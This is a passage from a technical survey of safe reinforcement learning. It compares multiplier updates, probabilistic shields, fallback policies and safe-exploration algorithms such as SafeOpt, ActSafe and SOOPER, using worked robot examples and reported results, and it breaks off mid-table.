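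Taking the lowest-risk action can lead to the kind of error seen in the almond-pouring experiment. Raising the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions is a sensible way to guard against this. Across five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Their method does not guarantee zero failures, because its critic must observe some failures to learn what failure is.

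### Subtracting weighted cost

The commonest alternative to a filter puts cost and task value into a single score:

$$V - \lambda C,$$

where C is the expected cost and λ is the multiplier. *SGPC* (2026) gives the usual form for deep reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the policy to maximise this score, using one critic for return and another for cost. The robot in the table takes D if λ is below 3.75, C if it is between 3.75 and about 11.7, and A if it is higher.

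No value of λ makes B the highest-scoring action. B scores higher than C only if λ is above 15, and higher than A only if λ is below 10. Yet B is Pareto-efficient, since every action with a higher task value also has a higher expected cost. On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and task value on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the best action is the last point this line touches as it moves upwards. B lies in a dent in the upper boundary of the points. At a cost of 4, the straight line from A to C has a task value of 73.3, while B's is only 70, so A or C scores higher than B whatever the value of λ.

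If the robot chooses randomly, taking A one third of the time and C two thirds of the time, its expected cost is 4 contacts, the same as B's, and its expected task value is 73.3. A designer who cares only about expected cost loses nothing if B is never chosen. When the expected cost can be as high as the limit of 6 contacts, the best mixture is C three quarters of the time and D one quarter, for an expected task value of 88.75. But for a designer who wants each individual choice to be safe, B is the right choice, because the mixture takes D a quarter of the time.

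As with the vase-avoiding policies in the opening example, a fixed λ can only give the two actions equal scores, so it cannot produce either mixture by itself.

The choice of cost estimate matters as much as the multiplier. With pessimistic costs instead of expected ones, the robot takes D if λ is below 5, B between 5 and 10, and A above 10. Now C is the action the robot never takes, whatever the multiplier, because its large uncertainty moves it to the right on the graph, below the line from B to D.

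### Adjusting the multiplier during training

A suitable λ varies a great deal between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised a fixed multiplier in steps and recorded the largest value up to which the agent kept at least 75% of its unpenalised return. It was 1 in a simple grid world and 30 in two of the four other environments. Most constrained algorithms therefore start with a guess and update it from the cost they observe:

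$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where J is the average cost per episode under the current policy, d is the budget and η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises while cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses among the four actions, starting with λ = 0. Each time, it takes the action with the best weighted score, then changes λ by that action's expected cost minus the budget of 6. It takes D twice, which raises λ to 6, then takes C three times, which lowers λ by 1 each time. At λ = 3, D has the best score again, and taking it returns λ to 6. From then on, the robot repeats three Cs and a D. Its average cost is exactly 6 and its average task value is 88.75. The changes in λ therefore produce the best mixture of actions,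 but they also make the robot regularly take D, whose expected cost is 3 contacts over the budget.

In real training the swings are larger, because the policy needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier. Suppose the average cost falls steadily from 45 contacts to a budget of 25 over 20 updates, with a step size of 0.035. The multiplier rises at every update, by about 7 in total, and peaks just as the cost reaches the budget. The policy keeps getting more cautious, so the cost falls well below 25 and the robot gives up return it could have earned within the budget. The multiplier starts to fall only once the cost is below the budget, and it may keep falling until the cost is over the budget again. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, a large starting value or step size for the multiplier can lead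 to low reward, while a small one can lead to violations.

Engineers who design controllers know this behaviour well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update is a form of integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They add the two other terms of a standard industrial controller, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

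$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here ξ is the latest cost minus the budget, I is the running total of ξ, kept at or above zero, ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost has fallen, and the K's are weights. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as cost exceeds the budget and removes that increase when cost returns to the budget. The derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is rising, even if cost is still below the budget. Stooke and colleagues reported less oscillation and the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

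Later tests have been less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 for the PID version and 16.7 for the plain multiplier. But the worst 1% of the PID version's episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the plain multiplier and 68 for an agent with no constraint. A multiplier responds to average cost, so it doesn't directly limit cost in the worst episodes.

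Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with a multiplier on four navigation and four running tasks, for a total of 2,480 runs. For each task they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, which showed roughly how much return was achievable at each cost level. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the plain update and a PID update at two budgets per task, with ten runs of each.

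The best fixed multiplier differed between tasks and between budgets on the same task, and no method was consistently best. On a goal-reaching task with a budget of 10, the plain update ended with an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while the PID update reached a return of 22.3 but went over budget with a cost of 27.5. On a pushing task with a budget of 25, the PID update had the highest return and stayed within the budget at 20.4, while the plain update finished slightly over at 25.4. Across the 16 combinations of task and budget, the average final cost was within the budget in 12 cases for the plain update and in 9 each for PID and the fixed multiplier.

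These results are weaker evidence against PID control than they look. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration and set its derivative weight to zero, which removes the term that anticipates rising cost. They also averaged over only the last 5% of training, so the results don't show how much harm each method caused earlier. The evidence is stronger that an automatic update does not reliably keep cost within the stated budget. Individual runs varied so much that a method within the budget on average could still produce runs well over it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter budget than the one they need.

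In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining oscillation to delay in the controller's response and sensitivity to its settings. Their controller estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and they report reductions of up to 74% in violations and 67% in average cost.

### Multiplying by the chance of safety

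Another family of rules multiplies task value by the probability that the action is safe. In the table, A scores 50, B scores 70, C scores 85 × 0.69 = 58.8 and D scores about 0.1, so the robot takes B. Multiplying by this probability penalises C for its uncertainty without a pessimism weight or a multiplier.

A drawback of multiplying safety by task value is that the result depends on where the task-value scale starts. If a designer subtracts 120 from every task value, perhaps by penalizing the robot for each step, the actions keep the same ranking by task value. But B now scores −50, C scores −24 and D scores −20 × 0.001 = −0.02, the highest of the four. Multiplying a negative number by a small probability brings it closer to zero, so the robot takes the most dangerous action.

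Constrained expected improvement, a rule from Bayesian optimisation, measures task value from a baseline, usually the best safe result so far. It multiplies the improvement over that baseline by the probability of safety, and anything below the baseline counts as zero. With a baseline of 50, A scores 0, B scores 20, C scores 35 × 0.69 = 24.2 and D scores less than 0.1, so the robot takes C. For any baseline below about 36 it would take B, because C's extra 15 points would be smaller relative to B's improvement. If the task values are also uncertain, the rule averages over the possible improvements, so actions with uncertain values score somewhat higher.

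Neither rule sets a minimum level of safety. Under the simple product, the robot would accept C's 31% chance of exceeding the budget if C's task value exceeded about 101. Accepting such a risk is reasonable when a violation only wastes a trial, as when a chemist's recipe fails a purity standard. When a violation does damage, the designer should first remove every action whose probability of being safe is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 95%, constrained expected improvement would choose B as well.

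A policy that picks actions at random can apply the same idea to its probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) builds the probability of safety into the policy, in a form that standard algorithms such as PPO can train through, and argues against sorting actions into safe and unsafe. As a simple illustration, suppose the robot would otherwise pick each of the four actions 25% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the action's chance of safety and rescaling gives A and B 37% each, C 26% and D about 0.05%, so the robot would almost never take D but would still take C about a quarter of the time.

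### Shields and the risk of the safest action

A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the environment to block unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect one to an agent. A pre-shield acts as a filter, giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system, but the designer has to credit the reward to the action the agent actually took, or the agent will learn that the blocked action was good.

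In some situations every action is risky, so a fixed limit on risk would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let p(s, a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking action a in state s, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices from then on. The shield permits the set

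$$\{a : \delta\,p(s,a) \le \min_{a'} p(s,a')\}.$$

The setting δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions by task value.

If violation means exceeding the budget, the robot in the table takes A under any practical δ. B's risk is only 0.003%, but that is about 50 billion times A's, so B passes only if δ is below about 0.00000000002. The rule compares risks by their ratio, which is not very informative when both are negligible. If one action has zero risk, any δ above zero blocks every action with nonzero risk. The choice varies more with δ if the rule uses expected contacts instead of risk. The robot then takes A if δ is above 0.5, B if it is above 0.4 and at most 0.5, C down to about 0.22, and D below that. Another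 remedy is to permit any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the safest action's. An allowance of one percentage point permits B but not C.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked 10 steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned in smaller mazes. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. The ghosts could take more than 10 steps to surround the player, so the shield acted too late. The agent also has to make progress, so when its score stops rising, Jansen and colleagues lower δ slightly to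 permit more actions, then restore it once progress resumes.

The risk of an episode can exceed a limit that each action appears to meet. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The total chance of failure is supposed to stay within 10%. The risky action looks acceptable at every step because, if the agent took only safe actions afterward, the risk from that step on would be exactly 10%. But an agent that takes the risky action all four times fails 34% of the time. A relative shield can let risk accumulate in a similar way.

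One remedy is to track the risk the agent has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define such a shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In the four-step example, the first risky action uses up the allowance of 10 percentage points. A second would add another 9, because the agent has a 90% chance of getting that far, so the shield blocks it.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of this kind can be both fully safe and fully permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that leads to certain failure, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of failure overall. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both does not. The shield can base its decision only on the agent's behaviour in the room it has entered. If it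 permits the dangerous action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both is certain to fail. Blocking the action in either room would prevent this, but would also interfere with an agent that was within the limit.

The shield that keeps count optimistically assumes that the agent would play safe wherever it did not go, so it permits too much in the two rooms. A pessimistic version is always safe, but in experiments it permitted only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would permit. As a compromise, Heck and colleagues start from the strictest shield and add one recorded choice at a time, provided the worst behaviour the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The agent cannot use a risky choice the first time it proposes it, but may be able to from the next episode on. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits the probabilities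 with which the agent chooses its actions, and proves that any policy within those limits is safe if its choices depend only on the current state.

All these guarantees depend on the model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot prevent harms that its model leaves out.

### When no action passes

Suppose the robot has only 2.5 contacts left. The pessimistic margins of A, B, C and D are then −0.5, −2.5, −6.5 and −8.5, so a filter rejects all four. The robot will still do something at the next step, so the designer has to decide in advance what it does when no action passes.

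The simplest answer is to take the safest action, here A. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this when no action meets a fixed limit on risk. A relative shield needs no such exception because it always permits the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is slightly more lenient and permits every action whose probability of safety is within κ of the best available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. If κ were measured in contacts instead of probability, a κ of 2 would permit both A and B, and the robot would take B for its higher task value, even though B's pessimistic cost is twice the remaining budget. κ should therefore be small, so that the emergency rule doesn't permit the actions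 the filter was meant to block.

The safest action at one step may still lead to a state where the agent cannot stay safe. A fallback policy is better when one exists, because it is a complete plan for staying safe. SOOPER avoids the problem because it accepts only actions that leave such a plan available. Shields with absolute guarantees use a similar idea. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the designer works backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state from which the environment could force a failure whatever the agent did. As long as the agent stays out of the marked states, it always has at least one safe action.

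If the fallback policy takes over when predicted danger reaches 70 and hands back control as soon as it falls to 69, the two policies can alternate every few steps without either finishing its manoeuvre. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use separate thresholds for the two switches. They measure danger as the estimated number of steps back to safety, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, and set it to its maximum if the robot is too close to a limit according to the distance measure.

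1. If the task policy is in control, estimate the danger of the fallback policy's proposed action. Switch to the fallback policy if the danger is above the upper threshold.
2. If the fallback policy is in control, estimate the danger of the task policy's proposed action. Hand control back if this danger is no higher than the lower threshold and the fallback action's danger is no higher than the upper one.

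Suppose the thresholds are 70 and 30 and, for simplicity, both actions have the same predicted danger, which is 50, 65, 72, 60, 45 and 28 over six steps. The fallback policy takes over at 72 and keeps control through 60 and 45, and the task policy resumes at 28. If both thresholds were 70, the task policy would resume at 60, when the cart is still far from safety.

On the cart that balances a pole, thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. Setting both to 30 led to no mistakes in any run, but the cart reached few of its goals. Setting both to 70 let it reach more goals but led to a catastrophic number of mistakes. On a simulated drone, however, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them seemed to make the drone less stable. It is hard to say why the results differ from only two environments, and a designer would have to test both equal and unequal thresholds.

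While the task policy is in control, step 1 checks only whether the fallback policy could recover from the present state. It doesn't check the action the task policy is about to take, so a single action could carry the robot from a danger of 60 to a state from which the fallback policy can't recover. This flaw may have contributed to the cart's late takeovers, along with the gaps in the fallback policy's training. Testing the task policy's action before taking it, as SOOPER does, would fix the flaw.

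### Matching the rule to the constraint

A designer should decide what the constraint is meant to limit before choosing the rule. In the example, taking C three quarters of the time and D one quarter is the best solution under an expected-cost budget, but it is unacceptable if every choice has to be safe.

| What the designer wants to limit | Rule that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over many episodes | Task value minus an adjusted multiplier times cost | Single episodes and early training can go far over the budget |
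| Expected cost of every policy used in training | Filter on pessimistic margins, with a fallback policy | Fails if the uncertainty estimates are too narrow |
| Cost of the worst episodes | Filter on an estimate of the worst-tail cost | Needs data from many bad episodes |
| Chance of failure in an episode | Shield that keeps count of the risk already taken | Needs a good model, and permits too much or too little |
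| Any failure at all | Shield with an absolute guarantee | Blocks actions with tiny risks |
| Risk at each step, where no action is very safe | Relative shield | Puts no limit on the total risk |
| Trials wasted on unsafe settings | Constrained expected improvement | Accepts a large risk for a large enough gain |

The log barrier is useful as an addition to a filter when even coming close to the limit is undesirable. The conservative critic's rule of taking the lowest-risk action suits problems where failure is catastrophic and no model or fallback policy exists. This rule sacrifices task value, because the robot takes A when B would also have been safe.

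Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine two rules, using a multiplier to train the policy and a filter to decide which of its actions the robot carries out. Training with the multiplier gradually leads the policy to propose safer actions, and the filter protects the robot in the meantime. The combination makes sense because a multiplier changes only when new cost data arrive, after any contacts have happened, whereas a filter can stop a dangerous action before the robot takes it.

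## Valuing actions that enlarge the known safe region

A filter on pessimistic margins can keep an agent repeating the same action. In the example with four actions, the filter makes the robot take B, although C has a higher task value and a 69% chance of fitting the budget. Each time the robot faces this choice, it learns more about B, while C stays as uncertain as before.

Suppose A and C cross the same part of the floor, so that data from A also apply to C, and ten uses of A would be enough to determine whether C fits the budget. Each use of A earns 20 less than B, so the robot gives up 200 in all. If C passes, every later use of it earns 15 more than B. Allowing for the 31% chance that C fails, the robot makes up the lost 200 on average after about 20 further choices. Task value and safety margin don't capture this benefit, because neither measures the information gained from an action.

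Ordinary reinforcement learning often encourages exploration through optimism, treating an uncertain action as if it had the highest plausible reward. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods do not address the need to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe. Optimism might raise C's estimated value to 120, but the filter would still block it. Optimism also gives the robot no reason to try A, whose task value is low.

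### Measuring what an action teaches

One measure is the width of the confidence interval around a prediction. For a Gaussian process, the width at a setting x is

$$w(x) = u(x) - \ell(x) = 2\beta\sigma(x),$$

where u and ℓ are the upper and lower bounds. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and β = 2, the width is 2.4.

For a group of neural networks like SOOPER's, the usual measure of the uncertainty that more data could reduce is how much their predictions disagree. If all the networks predict a 50% chance that a gust will push the robot left, the outcome is random, but the robot has nothing more to learn about it.

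Information gain also takes account of how noisy the measurement will be. For one measurement with noise variance ν, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1 + \sigma^2(x)/\nu\big).$$

With σ = 0.6 and ν = 0.04, the gain is 1.15. Raising the noise variance ν to 0.36 would leave the interval just as wide but reduce the gain to 0.35. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* uses this type of criterion to find the most informative setting among those that are safe with high probability.

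An action can score high on any of these measures without enlarging the safe region, because the robot might be very uncertain about something that is irrelevant to which other actions are safe.

### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt deals with this by choosing measurements based on what each could change. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a painful setting is unacceptable. In the original version, a single unknown function measures how good a setting is, and every setting the algorithm tries must score at least h. Each round has four steps.

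1. **Certify safe settings.** A setting x′ joins the certified set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·D(x, x′) ≥ h. Here D is the distance between the two settings, and L is the most the function can change per unit of distance.
2. **Find the settings that might enlarge the set.** A certified setting qualifies if its upper bound, put in place of ℓ(x) in step 1, would certify at least one new setting.
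3. **Find the settings that might be best.** A certified setting qualifies if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
4. **Test one setting.** Among all the settings that qualified in step 2 or step 3, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest interval, then updates its model.

Suppose a machine has settings numbered 1 to 10, one unit apart, with h = 3 and L = 1. SafeOpt has certified three of them.

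| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Might enlarge the set? | Might be best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 | Yes | No |

Setting 2 has the widest interval, but testing it could neither certify setting 1 nor show that setting 2 is the best. SafeOpt therefore tests setting 4, although setting 3 is better. If the test narrows setting 4's interval to between 4.1 and 4.4, setting 5 must score at least 3.1, so SafeOpt adds it to the certified set. If setting 5's interval runs from 3.1 to 5.3, that setting might be the best, so SafeOpt tests it next. An algorithm that tested only settings that might be best would have stayed at setting 3.

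Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within a chosen distance ε of the best one it can reach. If setting 7 is unsafe, for example, SafeOpt can never reach setting 8, however good it is, because the rule in step 1 certifies a setting only if it also certifies everything in between. Sui and colleagues note that no other algorithm could do better from the same starting set, slope limit and measurement accuracy.

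Later versions keep the same basic rule. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the slope limit and relies only on the confidence intervals. It reports that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the certified set, so choosing the setting with the widest interval tends to enlarge the set. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a setting counts as potentially enlarging the set if adding it to the Gaussian process would make the predicted safe region larger.

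Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt doesn't scale well because it has to examine every setting on a grid. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 settings and eight give 100 million. A neural network policy can have millions of parameters.

### A step that full caution refuses

SafeOpt can test any certified setting at any time, but a moving robot also has to reach a place and be able to leave it. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with a robot on a grid of squares whose heights range from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. It sees the heights of the neighboring squares when it enters a square.

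In one map, moving east would reveal much more of the terrain, but the way back depends on an unknown square south of the start. Only one of that square's five possible heights would block the return, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. When the required probability of being able to return to the start is 1, the robot stays at the start and never sees the terrain to the east. The requirement has to be set below 0.8 before the robot will go, because Moldovan and Abbeel's method uses a cautious approximation that overestimates the 20% risk as about 40%. This implies that the robot would stay put even if the designer required only 0.7.

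They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. The reduction was 7,680 when the required probability of return was 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. When the required probability was 1, safe exploration was impossible. With no safety requirement, the reduction was only 3,214, because the rover soon became stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn about this terrain, but strict caution left most of the map unexplored.

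### Learning the safe region first

ActSafe, the algorithm in As and colleagues' paper, extends this idea to policies too complex for a grid. It learns a model of the environment, along with the set of models that remain plausible given the data. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and looks for the safe policy that will teach it the most:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\sigma(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f} J_C(\pi,f) \le d,$$

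where σ is the model's uncertainty, f ranges over the plausible models and J is the expected cost per episode. As the uncertainty shrinks, the worst plausible cost of many policies falls below the budget d, and these policies become available. ActSafe then replaces σ with the reward and learns the task.

On two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that used only the average model was unsafe, as was an explorer with no constraint. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. In three navigation tasks with a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did much better than a greedy version that sought only reward. Greedy agents struggle with such rewards even without a constraint, so this result is better evidence for seeking information in general than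 for enlarging the safe region.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, also explore first and learn the task later. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, works on a grid. It considers squares certified as safe that are one move from a square that might be safe, and sends the agent along a certified path to the one with the widest confidence interval. It certifies a new square only if the agent can get there and back.

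CoLSafe-MDP's main advance is speed. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, whereas CoLSafe-MDP averages nearby measurements, so each update takes the same time however many there are. On a map of Martian terrain, its exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations, while an earlier method took 10.73 seconds and caused one. Murali and colleagues also report certifying nearly three times as many squares, but their figure of 1,979 can't be right because the 40 by 40 map has only 1,600. CoLSafe-MDP also needs more measurements than methods based on Gaussian processes, which is a poor trade-off for a designer whose main worry is what happens during each measurement.

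### One objective for safety and task

Wendl and colleagues argue that exploring first has two drawbacks. The agent spends effort on a policy unrelated to the task. For example, a robot might map a corner of the room that it will never need to cross. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, so returns during exploration can be arbitrarily poor.

Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns about safety and the task together. Between real episodes, it plans in its learned model with the objective

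$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r_t + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\sigma_t\big)\Big],$$

where one λ is for finding better ways to do the task and the other for enlarging the set of safe policies. Because both multiply the same model uncertainty σ, only their sum affects the result.

The adjusted reward r̃ is the ordinary reward when an action passes the budget test. If the action fails, the planned episode ends, and r̃ is a pessimistic estimate of the return the fallback policy would earn from that state. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback policy when it can earn more by staying in control. Earlier methods also ended episodes this way, but the designer had to choose the final reward by hand.

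For example, suppose the robot expects a return of 12 and a total uncertainty of 2 if it keeps to the edge of the floor. If it heads between the vases, it expects to earn 5 before an action fails the budget test and 4 more under the fallback policy, with a total uncertainty of 6. Ignoring discounting, the scores are 12 + 2λ and 9 + 6λ, where λ is the sum of the two weights, so the robot goes between the vases if λ is above 0.75. In the real episode, it collects data about the route before the fallback policy takes over. If the data show that the rest of the route is safe, the robot can later complete it and earn, say, 16.

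In SOOPER, uncertainty raises an action's estimated cost in the budget test and its estimated value in the objective, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations until the test stops it.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from two standard collections and a race car simulator. They trained a cautious starting policy in one version of each environment, then changed the dynamics and let SOOPER, SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual continue learning from that policy. Like SOOPER, SAILR hands control to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for solving CMDPs and do not guarantee safety during training. They ran each algorithm five times with different random seeds.

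For each algorithm, Wendl and colleagues recorded the largest cost at any point in training, a stricter test than the final cost. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, though the costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes, so single episodes may have gone over. On each task, SOOPER improved on the starting policy at least as much as any other algorithm that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when it learned from camera images, and when its starting policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

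They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy. The reward doubled partly because the starting policy was so cautious, but the experiment shows that an agent can improve a great deal on real hardware without exceeding its cost limit during training.

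*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that bonuses like SOOPER's need careful tuning, and replaces them with a minimum total uncertainty. Its algorithm, SBSRL, looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet this minimum and are safe in every sampled model. In the example above, the robot would keep to the edge if the minimum were 1.5 and go between the vases if it were 3. The agent therefore explores only when it would learn too little from the most rewarding safe policy. Exploration ends once no safe policy reaches the minimum.

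On the pendulum task, SBSRL approached the best policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. It also safely improved a real race car's policy in three runs. The designer still has to choose the minimum, and the pendulum results varied with that choice. A higher minimum sometimes sped up learning, although in theory a lower one gives a better final policy.

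### Limiting optimism by cost

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm that learns its critics from stored experience and uses neither a model of the environment nor a fallback policy. To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's recommended action in the direction that most increases an optimistic estimate of return. If the predicted cost is already over budget, it instead uses a direction predicted neither to lower return nor to raise cost.

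COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. If the predicted cost is within budget but rises in the chosen direction, the shift is

$$\min\Big(\eta,\; \frac{d-\hat Q_C}{g}\Big),$$

where η is the largest shift normally allowed, Q̂ is the mean predicted cost and g is the rate at which that cost rises. With a budget of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a rate of 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. COX-Q also reduces η when recent costs have exceeded the budget.

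This is a weaker safeguard than a pessimistic margin because the limit uses the mean cost estimate, which would allow action C. While the predicted cost is within budget, COX-Q explores only to increase return and assigns no value to information about safety, so it would not favor action A.

On four walking and running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept its training cost near or below the budget, especially after the early stages. On five navigation tasks, where contacts were rarer, its critics underestimated cost at first and the agent went over budget. Versions without cost-limited exploration did about as well on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was biased cost estimates rather than the exploration rule.

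They also trained simulated cars in traffic. The table compares COX-Q with ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the resulting cost, and CAL, which estimates cost cautiously and does not explore optimistically. The test figures are the number of collisions in 2,000 episodes.

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Test collisions: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
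| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

ORAC had two to three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. Both used the same type of critic, so the difference probably comes from the exploration rule. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training but more test collisions than COX-Q, which suggests that some extra risk in training led to a safer final policy. However, CAL used different critics, and Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per scenario.

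### What each method takes for granted

All these methods depend on knowledge that the agent has before it starts, or on estimates that it can't fully check.

| Method | What it assumes | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe first setting, a known maximum slope and valid error bars | It has no safe first test, or certifies unsafe settings |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | Realistic probabilities for unseen terrain | The robot enters places it can't leave |
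| ActSafe | Safe starting policies, smooth dynamics and calibrated uncertainty | Exploration is unsafe from the start, or becomes unsafe as the set grows |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy, smooth dynamics and calibrated uncertainty | The fallback policy takes over too late |
| SBSRL | A safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and enough sampled models | Every sampled model misses the same danger |
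| CoLSafe-MDP | A safe starting area, known effects of every move and a known maximum slope | The agent plans unsafe paths or certifies unsafe squares |
| COX-Q | Accurate cost critics | The agent exceeds the budget while the critics are still learning |

A safe start is hard to provide for a neural network with random initial weights. In ActSafe's experiments with camera images, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. ActSafe compares this period to practice under supervision. The results show that the agent can stay mostly safe after such a period, but they don't show that it can do so without one.

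SOOPER's proof assumes that, from every state, the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint. Being safe from the starting position does not guarantee this. For example, a policy that drives safely from the start line may not meet the condition when it takes over in the middle of a fast turn.

The smoothness assumption determines how far the agent can generalise from each measurement. In the SafeOpt example, setting 4's lower bound of 4.1 certified setting 5 because the function was assumed to change by at most 1 per unit. If it could change by 2, setting 5 might score as low as 2.1, below the limit of 3. This makes sudden changes, such as the edge of a table, especially dangerous.

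In several experiments, agents did worse when they ignored their uncertainty. SBSRL violated constraints on both swing-up tasks when it checked safety only in the average model. When Moldovan and Abbeel's rover planned with average probabilities, it did as badly as a rover with no safety requirement, even though its required probability of return was 0.98.

Checking several sampled models is safer, but SBSRL's proof requires enough samples that at least one is close to the truth, and that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If one variable needs about 440 samples for 95% confidence, four similar variables need about 1.5 billion. The real race car's controller used 45 input values and only a small group of neural networks, so the proof does not apply to it, and the evidence for its safety is its good record over three runs.

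## Counting the harm done during training

The same training record can look safe or unsafe depending on how an evaluator adds up the costs. Consider two runs, X and Y, each with four episodes of 100 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 10 per episode. Every episode of X has 10 unsafe steps, with safe steps between them. The episodes of Y have 0, 20, 0 and 20 unsafe steps, and the 20 unsafe steps are consecutive each time.

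| Measure | How to compute it | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
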